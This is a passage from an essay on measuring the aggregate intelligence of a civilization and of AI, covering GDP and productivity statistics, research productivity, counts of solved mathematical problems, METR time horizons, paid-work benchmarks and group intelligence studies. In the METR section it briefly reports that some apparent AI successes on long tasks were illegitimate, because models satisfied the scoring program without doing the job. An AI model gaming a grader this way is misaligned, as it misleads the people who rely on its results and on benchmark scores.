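AI models are replaced much faster than lamps were. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and that less than three years later a faster model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. The price fell 500-fold, but a statistician who always recorded the newest model's price might find hardly any change, because companies often charge similar prices for each new flagship.

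The correction is also harder for thinking than for light. Nordhaus could compare a candle with a bulb because both produce lumens, but thinking has no such unit. The 500-fold figure uses a test score in place of lumens, so it depends on which test is chosen. To calculate the real output of thinking, economists first need to know how much better the new thinking is, which is what output was supposed to measure.

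### Free answers and unpriced discoveries

GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it misses much of the value of free services. When a household stops buying encyclopedias and looks things up online, measured output can fall while the household learns more. In 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to estimate the missing value by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services. The median answer for search engines was about $17,500 a year. Hardly anybody pays for a search engine, so apart from advertising, almost none of that value appears in GDP. People may exaggerate in such surveys, since few of them could pay $17,500 a year to keep searching, but even a tenth of that sum would be large.

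When a free chatbot answers a legal question, the client gets help but a lawyer loses a fee, so GDP can fall while more people get their legal problems solved.

Economic output also measures discoveries poorly. National accounts treat research as an investment and value much of it at what it cost, so a failed research program can add as much to GDP as a successful one. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have no market price. It would add to GDP mainly through spending on salaries and computing power, so the same proof from a cheaper AI would add less. Later uses of a discovery can raise output, but they may take decades to arrive. Output is therefore a better measure of routine work that people buy than of the new ideas emphasized in many forecasts about AI.

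### What is left after counting workers and machines

Economists have a standard way to separate growth that comes from more workers and machines from growth that comes from using them better. Robert Solow introduced this *growth accounting* in 1957. In its simplest form, it is

$$g_A = g_Y - s_K\,g_K - (1-s_K)\,g_L$$

Here *g* is a yearly growth rate, *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is hours worked. Capital's share of income, *s_K*, is often about a third. If output grows 3 percent, capital 4 percent and hours 1 percent, capital accounts for 1.33 points of growth and labor for 0.67. The remaining 1 point is the growth of *total factor productivity* (TFP).

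Total factor productivity (TFP) is a flawed measure of a civilization's intelligence. It is the extra output that people get from the same resources, so better science raises it. But it is calculated as a residual, so it also contains everything that economists failed to count elsewhere. It rises when workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, and it usually falls in a recession, when factories stand half idle, even though people haven't become less intelligent. Any error in the price index also ends up in TFP.

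TFP can also leave out thinking done by AI, because growth accounting treats chips as capital. If a bank rents chips that do the work of a thousand analysts, growth accounting attributes the additional output to capital rather than TFP. A civilization could double its thinking by building data centers, and TFP might not change if the chips earned only a normal return.

### How research effort becomes growth

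Economists who study long-run growth also want to know where TFP comes from. Many of their models use a *research production function*, which relates new ideas to research effort and existing knowledge. One version is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\,A^{-\beta}\,S$$

*A* is the level of TFP, which represents the ideas a civilization already has, and the left-hand side is the yearly growth rate of *A*. *S* is research effort, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows. If *β* is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep the economy growing at the same rate forever, but if it is positive, the number of researchers has to keep rising to maintain that rate.

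Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether it is zero. They divided the growth that researchers achieved by their effort, and called the result *research productivity*. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment.

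Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They collected data on research spending from 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while the rate of doubling stayed roughly the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give a fall of 8-fold to 26-fold. Intel's spending alone would give a fall of 347-fold, but Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

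For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research results by growth in total factor productivity (TFP) and research effort by spending on intellectual property. That spending is mostly research and development, but it also includes software, books and films. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity, or TFP growth per unit of effort, has fallen 41-fold. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort, because TFP growth slowed by less than half. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

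The decline in research productivity is widespread but not universal. Productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the publicly traded firms studied. It also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, but rose slightly for cotton under one of two ways of counting research. In some areas of cancer research, it rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before declining.

The whole economy has an estimated *β* of 3.4, so each doubling of TFP makes the next percentage gain about ten times as hard. For chips the estimate is only 0.2, so each doubling of density makes the next one about 15 percent harder. Research productivity fell quickly in semiconductors because firms expanded their research very fast and chip density doubled many times.

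The formula can also convert the 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* into growth in TFP. The calculation assumes that AI effort grows at that rate from the moment it equals human effort, that TFP is growing 1.5 percent a year at that moment, and that *β* stays at 3.4. TFP would then rise as much in about three years as it normally does in a century. Over that time, research effort would grow about 10,000-fold, but TFP only about 4.4-fold.

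That calculation probably overestimates the speed of progress. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by total spending, which paid for laboratories as well as researchers, whereas AI might multiply only the thinking. They also assumed that twice the effort produces twice the ideas. When they instead assumed that researchers partly duplicate one another's work, the yearly fall in research productivity for the whole economy shrank from 5.3 to 4.1 percent. Copies of one AI model might duplicate much more of each other's work.

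### A duller civilization or harder problems

Research productivity and TFP growth both give strange results as measures of intelligence. If research productivity measured intelligence, each American research dollar would now buy far less of it than in the 1930s. TFP growth slowed by a factor of about 1.8, so by that measure America would have become a little more than half as intelligent, despite putting 23 times as much effort into research.

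A better explanation is that the problems became harder, which can slow researchers' progress even if their ability hasn't declined. Today's chip designers could easily reproduce a chip from 1971, but they are paid to improve on everything their predecessors did. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now receive their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn before they can add anything.

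Part of the fall in research productivity also comes from the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. The choice of benchmark reverses the result for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million times, and the number added each year grows by the same factor. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold if measured by percentage growth, but rose more than 160,000-fold if measured by the number of transistors added.

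This objection is much weaker for the economy as a whole. At 1.5 percent a year, TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s. Even if we count absolute additions to TFP instead of percentages, each unit of research effort added less than a tenth as much in the 2000s as in the 1930s.

Some of the decline may reflect worse use of researchers. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may spend more on defending their market position, and that cuts in basic research may have hurt later work. A civilization that assigns its best engineers to blocking competitors has less aggregate intelligence than one that assigns them to new products. We can't tell from the data how much of the 41-fold fall comes from such waste. But harder problems seem more likely to be the main cause, because research productivity fell in fields as different as wheat breeding and chip design.

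To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would have to give people from different periods the same problems. That would measure an equivalent number, which output statistics can't provide.

### Ideas that outrun the capacity to carry them out

Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski draw a different lesson from these findings in *The Eternal Complement*. The essay appeared on 1 October 2026 in *Intelligence Age*, an OpenAI blog whose posts give their writers' views, not the company's (Ball 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) has published a translation, *OpenAI员工长文*.

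Economists call two inputs *complements* if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Asirvatham and Mokski argue that brilliant ideas and the ability to carry them out are complements. They call that ability "institutional intelligence", which includes the laws, financing, supply chains and everyday work that turn an idea into something real. Galileo's telescope was two lenses and a tube, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organizations in 14 countries. Even in a civilization of a billion Einsteins, most of them would have to do work such as quarrying stone, keeping accounts and maintaining equipment.

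Some researchers expect AI to change what is scarce in two stages. At first, AI makes ideas easier to carry out, because it can write code, search unfamiliar literature and turn sketches into prototypes. The scarce resource is then taste, the ability to judge which projects are worth doing. Later, AI may produce good ideas faster than laboratories, factories and power stations can handle, making the capacity to carry them out scarce again.

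What happens after that depends on how much can be worked out without new evidence. In a *civilization of depth*, better reasoning, simulation and use of old data reduce the number of experiments needed. Einstein's work on relativity, which drew on very little experimental data, is the model for this case. In a *civilization of width*, nature is too complicated for this, and progress requires ever more experiments and equipment. A superintelligence might then design experiments much faster than they could be run. Drug development is closer to this case, since companies still have to test new medicines on large numbers of people.

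Asirvatham and Mokski use the figures from Bloom and colleagues as evidence that progress needs more and more support. The figures are consistent with that but don't establish it, because Bloom and colleagues combined thinkers, technicians and equipment into one measure of effort and so can't show which became the bottleneck. They also count an idea only once it raises productivity. If researchers had plenty of good ideas but too few laboratories, research productivity would fall just as it would if they had run out of good ideas.

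The essay's distinction between width and depth also affects how to interpret GDP. In a civilization of width, thinking could increase a thousandfold while output rose slowly, because most of the new ideas would still be untested, as the bottleneck formula describes. A civilization of depth might also have modest output, because it would learn a great deal without building much. We therefore could not tell from slow GDP growth whether a civilization had few ideas, lacked the means to carry them out, or could learn while building little.

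### AI in the growth figures

So far, AI has affected growth figures most clearly through what companies spend to build it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. Without AI, growth would not necessarily have been close to zero, because the category includes ordinary computers and software, many of the chips were imported, and some of the money and electricity would have gone to other projects. The figure also measures the construction of data centers, not what the models in them accomplish.

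Evidence that AI has made the whole economy more productive is weaker. US output per hour grew faster between 2023 and 2025 than it did on average in the 2010s, but a few years of faster growth aren't enough to show that AI caused it. Large gains inside AI companies, such as the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, have little direct effect on the national average because these companies employ a tiny share of the workforce.

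In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. He put the share at about 4.6 percent and the saving at about 14 percent, which gives a gain of roughly 0.7 percent. The method is reasonable for small changes, but these inputs came from studies of much weaker models and left out new products and scientific discoveries. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved half the cost of each, the same multiplication would give 25 percent, a historic gain in productivity but far less than a tenfold increase.

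We can also estimate when AI services should become visible in GDP. By the rule about spending shares, if AI services took 0.1 percent of world spending, a tenfold increase in their quantity would add about 0.2 percent to world output, which is easy to miss. At a share of 1 percent, the same increase would add about 2.3 percent. That would be hard to overlook if it happened within a year, since world output normally grows around 3 percent a year. If AI developers reach the projected $1 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027, the share would be a little under 1 percent. However, the increase would appear in the statistics only if price indexes recorded the falling cost of AI work, and Nordhaus's history of lighting gives little reason to expect that.

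The history of earlier computers is a reason to be cautious about interpreting weak figures. Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. TFP growth recovered in the 1990s, enough that research productivity rose slightly in Bloom and colleagues' data. Economists still disagree about whether that recovery was the start of a lasting change or a temporary jump. Statistical agencies also publish their first estimates of GDP about a month after a quarter ends and revise them for years, so developers might already have replaced the models that caused an acceleration by the time the agencies could confirm it.

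## Measuring by problems solved

We could list unsolved problems and count how many are solved each year. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would immediately add to this count, though it would hardly change GDP. Mathematicians have long kept such lists, including David Hilbert's 23 problems from 1900. The count has a true zero and leaves out failed attempts. A solution also counts the same whether a person, a machine or a team of both found it, which suits a measure of aggregate intelligence.

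### The most-discussed open problems

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) applied this idea to the wave of AI results in mathematics. Binder used zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature, to rank open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers. The ranking changes from year to year. When mathematicians solve a problem, it drops out and the next most-discussed one moves up.

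In the six months to December 2026, people and AI systems solved 32 of the top 100 problems. That is more than mathematicians solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and again in 2008. Binder also compared problems at different ranks:

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Yearly chance of a solution, 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
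| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0 percent | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0 percent | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1 percent | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3 percent | 63 | 47 times |

In the past, the most famous problems were solved about as often as the obscure ones. The famous problems are probably harder, but more people work on them. So the ranking measures attention rather than difficulty.

AI's solutions look much like earlier human ones. In Binder's top 300, explicit counterexamples, which are single cases that show a general claim to be false, account for a fifth of AI results and a quarter of the problems people solved over the last decade. Some mathematicians had suspected that language models are mainly good at finding counterexamples, but AI has not just solved one easy type of problem, which makes the comparison with the past fairer.

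### Sixteen times or sixty-eight

Thirty-two problems in six months is an annual rate of 64. The multiple depends on which earlier rate we divide by:

| Baseline | Problems a year | 64 a year is |
|---|---|---|
| Record years, 1984 and 2008 | 4 | 16 times as many |
| Average, 1975–2025 | 1.06 | 60 times as many |
| Average, 1992–2025 | Less than 0.94 | More than 68 times as many |
| Half of all conjectures solved in 100 years | 0.7 | 92 times as many |

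The last baseline comes from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found a half-life of about 100 years. The 92 is only a rough figure because those conjectures come from a different list.

The record years are a poor baseline because they were probably lucky. If mathematicians solve about one of the top 100 problems a year at random times, chance should produce roughly one year with four or more solutions in half a century, and there were two such years. Dividing by a long-run average makes more sense. But the annual rate of 64 is also questionable, because it assumes that the next six months will be as productive as the last. If we count only problems solved in the latest twelve months, we get at least 32, or eight times the record.

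A forecaster could therefore accurately report that mathematics has become eight times or 92 times as fast, depending on the baseline and the period. A reader needs to know both to interpret the multiple.

None of these multiples is an equivalent number, because mathematical work doesn't always divide perfectly among more people. Binder calculates that the last six months brought more than 25 years of normal progress on the top 300 problems. If the work divided perfectly, about 50 copies of the earlier mathematical profession could have matched that in six months. But Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and 50 copies of him probably wouldn't have finished it in seven weeks.

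### Backlogs, hard problems and half-solved ones

A yearly rate is also misleading when a new ability is applied to a backlog of old problems. Suppose a new AI model can solve only 32 of the 100 problems. It might solve all 32 within six months and then nothing more, however long it ran. The annual rate would fall from 64 to zero, although the model was as capable as before. To keep solving 64 problems a year, developers would have to keep improving their models, and they would then finish the remaining 68 problems in about 13 months.

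Binder's method postpones this by replacing solved problems with less discussed ones. But the supply of good problems may not keep up. According to a warning on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, people are now mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If the count falls in 2027, we won't know whether solvers have become weaker, the remaining problems are harder, or mathematicians have run short of interesting questions. Falling research productivity in the economy is ambiguous for a similar reason.

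The count also gives every problem one point. From limited data on nine problems, Binder estimates that a successful solution took an average of 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which cost about $110. One H100 chip could do that in under eight hours. The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow, took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations and cost $2.7 million. If we weighted problems by the computing they required, this one would count the same as 24,000 typical ones.

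Weighting problems by human effort would give a different total. Binder takes the work behind one paper, about 0.37 years of full-time research, as a rough minimum for a human solution. Wiles's seven years would then count as 19 typical problems. Nobody has shown that the problems that take AI the most computing would also take people the most years.

It isn't always clear whether a problem has been solved, either. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 percent of these problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The release contains about 230 solved problems, or about 330 if partial solutions count.

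The failures matter too if we want to judge the model rather than the civilization. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them, compared with 45 percent in an earlier announcement. The new problems were probably harder, since it is very unlikely that the model's ability fell fivefold within weeks. We can learn little from a success rate without a description of the problems.

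Language models can also choose the problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has them compare problems in pairs by fame, importance within the field and practical use. Judgments by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models get full weight, while those by the Chinese model DeepSeek get 90 percent. Leech and colleagues count proofs for 90 of these 500 problems in OpenAI's release. This 18 percent comes from one company on one day, so it doesn't conflict with Binder's 32 percent, which covers all solvers over six months. ProofAtlas lists 243 problems as "subcases solved", and classifying them only as open or solved would hide this partial progress.

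A count can even rise when nobody discovers anything. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of the problems years earlier. In October 2025, OpenAI announced solutions to ten Erdős problems that turned out to be in the literature already. Finding a forgotten proof helps a civilization use what it knows, but we should count it separately from finding a new one.

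Publishing a list of problems in advance, with a fixed rule for success, avoids several of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems whose answers a program can check. For example, nobody has found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer could check a proposed grid almost instantly. But a list limited to such problems leaves out many important ones, whose solutions are explanations or general proofs instead of objects that a short program can test.

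### From mathematics to everything else

Even a perfect count of mathematical solutions covers only a small part of what a civilization does. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was asked about the practical implications of OpenAI's October results, he knew of none. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) explains that this is normal for mathematics. He expects mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them for many things, some of them practical. Meanwhile, a civilization could solve conjectures 60 times as fast as before without becoming any better at curing diseases or preventing wars.

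DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and argue that such solutions are not yet part of mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading it, criticizing it, generalizing it and using it in their own work. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that hundreds of unread proofs use up attention without adding to understanding, and they call OpenAI's release industrial pollution.

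This seems too harsh where a computer has checked the proof, because other researchers can then rely on the theorem before anyone understands why it is true. But their distinction between proving a result and absorbing it matters for measurement. If a civilization has proved 372 results and its mathematicians have absorbed ten, a count of solutions includes the 372 theorems it can build on but misses the ten new ways of thinking it has gained.

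The list would be hard to extend to other fields because solved problems are unusually easy to count in mathematics. Mathematicians agree on what would settle the Riemann hypothesis. Doctors would find it much harder to agree on when they had "solved" depression, and citizens would find it harder still to agree on when they had solved poverty. A list for the whole civilization would also need a weight for each problem, and neither papers nor prices provide good weights.

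### METR's time horizon

Instead of counting solved problems equally, METR measures how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a person. It introduced this *time horizon* in March 2025 in the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The calculation has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software. One of the long ones, speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours.
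2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they need. For some long tasks, it estimates the time instead.
3. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The chance falls as tasks get longer.
5. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

We can write the curve as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

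where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds on 80 percent of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks, a third of 24-hour tasks and a fifth of 48-hour tasks.

METR has since added more tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web summary of METR's data as of October 2026, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. METR first reported 14.5 hours, then corrected an error in the curve fitting. Since 2023, the horizon of leading models has doubled about every 129 days, with a 95 percent range of 104 to 158 days.

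The yearly growth rate again depends on when the trend starts. The original paper found a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. A doubling every 129 days is about sevenfold growth a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold. *METR time horizons now 10x year* starts the trend in 2024 and gets about tenfold. The original figure covers models from 2019 on, while the later estimates leave out the slower early years and include newer models.

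METR's tests have too few hard tasks to measure the newest models well. METR writes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a larger set, but it also contains few tasks that the strongest models fail. If the trend has continued, the best models of December 2026 should have a horizon of about 60 hours, but METR would need many tasks lasting a week or more to confirm that.

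The longest tasks also give the least reliable measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* warns against taking the exact number of hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and people often guessed how long those would take. According to Metavert, METR also reviewed tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate, since a model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the job.

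These problems make the current level uncertain, but the time horizon has still been useful for forecasting. The same essay describes a forecast, based on the earlier trend, that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. A model reached half of the central estimate by February. Forecasters could see this large error within weeks because they had a number to compare with their prediction, which they did not have for Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human.

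### Whether twice the hours means twice the ability

Hours have a true zero, so a 12-hour task is exactly twice as long as a six-hour task, but it doesn't necessarily take twice the ability. Someone who can type names into a spreadsheet for six hours can probably do it for 12, because the second half of the job needs only patience. By contrast, a one-hour proof may require an idea that patience can't supply.

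One way to give the ratio a more definite meaning is to treat it as a ratio of reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI agents may have a roughly constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each hour a task would take a human. If so, an agent with twice the horizon makes half as many fatal mistakes per hour of such work. But reliability is only one part of intelligence.

The other way uses METR's curve. When *β* is 1, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal the horizon divided by the length of the task. A model with twice the horizon then has twice the odds on every task. The data fit this fairly well. The curve predicts that the horizon for 50 percent success is four times the horizon for 80 percent, and Metavert reports that METR put some models at 16 hours or more for 50 percent and three to four hours for 80 percent.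 Metavert adds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. A claim that one model's horizon is ten times another's therefore doesn't depend much on the chosen success rate, which is a strength of the measure.

But a time horizon does depend on the kind of task. A pocket calculator can do arithmetic that would take a person weeks, so its time horizon on arithmetic would far exceed the horizon of any model METR has tested on software. "Twice the horizon" is therefore meaningful for a stated set of tasks, just as an equivalent number is. We also can't infer from a horizon how many people a model can replace, since a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in 20 minutes, or fail at it half the time.

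### Paid projects and a research institute's own work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, unlike much of the work that people pay for. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI on paid work. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and its score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

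The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 99, or 41.3 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

In 13 months, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, a 16.5-fold increase. The failure rate fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, a factor of 1.7, and the odds of success rose about 27-fold. All three ratios correctly describe the same change, and none is a better measure than the others of how many times more intelligent the best agent became.

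The difficulty of the projects matters even more. Suppose the newer agent's odds are 27 times the older one's on projects of any difficulty:

| Projects | Older agent succeeds | Newer agent succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.1 percent | 2.7 percent | 27 |
| As in the index | 2.5 percent | 41.3 percent | 16.5 |
| Moderate | 50 percent | 96.5 percent | 1.9 |
| Easy | 90 percent | 99.6 percent | 1.1 |

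The agents are the same in every row, so someone who wants a larger or smaller multiple can get it by choosing harder or easier projects. A success rate also can't exceed 100 percent, so no future agent can score more than 2.4 times as high as Fable 5.2 on this index, however intelligent it is. Researchers who combine many benchmarks into one index try to correct for difficulty.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used a stricter standard. It tested AI models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. The staff graded the results by hand against what they expect of one another. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent of the available points.

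Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but that no model met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor in analyzing a data center.

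So Fable 5.2 scores 82 percent if we count points and zero if we count tasks done to the employee standard. All six models score zero by that standard, so Epoch AI's test gives no ratio between them. The zeros are still informative for an employer, because they mean that every piece of work would have to be corrected before use. But an employer who needs only rough drafts might already save a lot of time.

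### Work that a computer can check

AI's record on open mathematical problems looks much stronger than its record on Epoch AI's office work. In the November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, any count of the checkable problems a civilization has solved will exaggerate how much its general capability has grown.

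One possible cause of such a gap is how models are trained. Developers can automatically reward a model millions of times for writing programs that pass tests or proofs that pass a checker. For a research plan or a poster, they need human judgments, which are slower and less consistent.

The other mechanism operates when the model is in use. If a model finds a proof in 1 percent of independent attempts, 500 attempts have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out. If it writes excellent research plans at the same rate, 500 attempts will produce about five, but somebody has to recognize them, as in any of Steiner's disjunctive tasks. So a small difference in how well people or machines can check results may cause a large difference in what a data center full of copies achieves, even if one copy is equally good at finding proofs and planning research.

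Epoch AI's test supports this explanation. The models often reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference would gain little from producing 500 research plans and choosing among them.

The Remote Labor Index is evidence on the other side. No program can check whether an animation is as good as a professional's, yet the best score on it rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months. In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher who tried to automate his own work found that AI failed every task, and by October the best models earned about two thirds of the points on a broader set of tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2, before its release, for something impressive to show his readers.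 It made a video with humor and a twist ending, which he considered expert-level work. He still found important areas where AI falls well behind people, but simple errors no longer explain the gap.

AI is therefore improving quickly at both kinds of work, and the disagreement is about whether the gap between them is growing. The published figures can't settle this because they cover different periods and measure different things. The yearly chance that anyone in the world solves a given top-300 mathematics problem rose about 50-fold, while a single agent's odds of success on freelance projects rose about 27-fold. The distinction between the two kinds of work is also less clear than it sounds. A freelance project comes with detailed instructions, even though only people can judge the result, whereas planning a research project includes deciding what is worth finding out. If the main difficulty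 is choosing the goal, better methods for grading open-ended work won't remove it.

To test the claim properly, researchers could give the same experts and successive AI models both checkable and open-ended tasks, record how long the experts take on each task, and calculate a separate time horizon for each kind of task. If the horizon for checkable tasks kept doubling every four months while the horizon for open-ended tasks doubled once a year, the ratio between them would grow fourfold each year. If both doubled equally fast, the ratio would stay constant, although the difference in hours would keep growing.

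## Testing groups and societies as wholes

A count of solved problems depends on which problems people chose to work on. Psychologists avoid this difficulty with individuals by giving everyone the same varied tasks, and since 2010 some have tested small groups the same way. If groups have a general ability, researchers might hope to test a company, a country or even a civilization as a whole.

### A general factor for groups

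*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed as a team. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer. The game didn't count towards the group's score, so the researchers could check whether the score predicted how well the group played.

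Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. Woolley and colleagues used the approach behind Spearman's general factor to extract a *collective intelligence factor*, or *c*. It explained 43 percent of the variance in the groups' scores, and the next factor explained 18 percent. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor usually explains 30 to 50 percent.

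With five tasks, the first factor would explain 20 percent of the variance even if the tasks had nothing in common, and chance raises that figure in a small sample. Woolley and colleagues' own check found that a factor had to explain more than about 28 percent to stand out from chance. At 43 percent, *c* passes that threshold but leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. It also reflects some tasks much more than others, with a correlation of 0.86 with the visual puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.38 with brainstorming.

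A second study of 152 groups gave similar results. Across both studies, *c* had only a weak relationship with how intelligent the members were:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Inequality in speaking turns | −0.41 |

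Social sensitivity here means skill at judging people's feelings from pictures of their eyes, as measured by a test. Women scored higher on the test, which seems to explain most of the correlation between *c* and the share of women in a group. Only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded speaking turns. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

In the first study, *c* had a correlation of 0.52 with success at checkers, while the members' average intelligence had one of only 0.18. The final task in the second study was to design buildings under strict rules. Intelligence had a correlation of 0.33 with results when 63 people did the task alone, and average intelligence had one of 0.18 when groups did it. These samples are too small to distinguish 0.33 from 0.18 reliably, so the difference does not show that individual intelligence matters less in groups. Random groups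 also differ less in average intelligence than individuals do (for groups of three, about 58 percent as much), which makes any effect of the average harder to detect.

### The dispute over *c*

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed six samples with 487 groups and concluded that the data did not support a general factor with much influence across a wide range of tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. The psychologists Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta had already tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences in group IQ, while turn-taking, social sensitivity and the share of women had no significant relationship with it. If they are right, group intelligence tests mostly measure the members' individual IQs.

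In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected 19 samples and found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. The average correlation between members' IQ and *c* was 0.10 in the Woolley group's studies and 0.32 in the two independent studies that reported it.

The choice of tasks may explain much of this. Bates and Gupta used many tasks from standard IQ tests, and these correlated strongly with one another. Another independent team, Barlow and Dennis, asked online groups to brainstorm, choose students for admission and plan shopping, and found no general factor. *High-performing teams* cites a comparison of experiments in which a single factor appeared only for well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles. On tasks involving conflict, planning or creativity, groups had several separate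 abilities. The same paper finds no significant link between group IQ and turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women.

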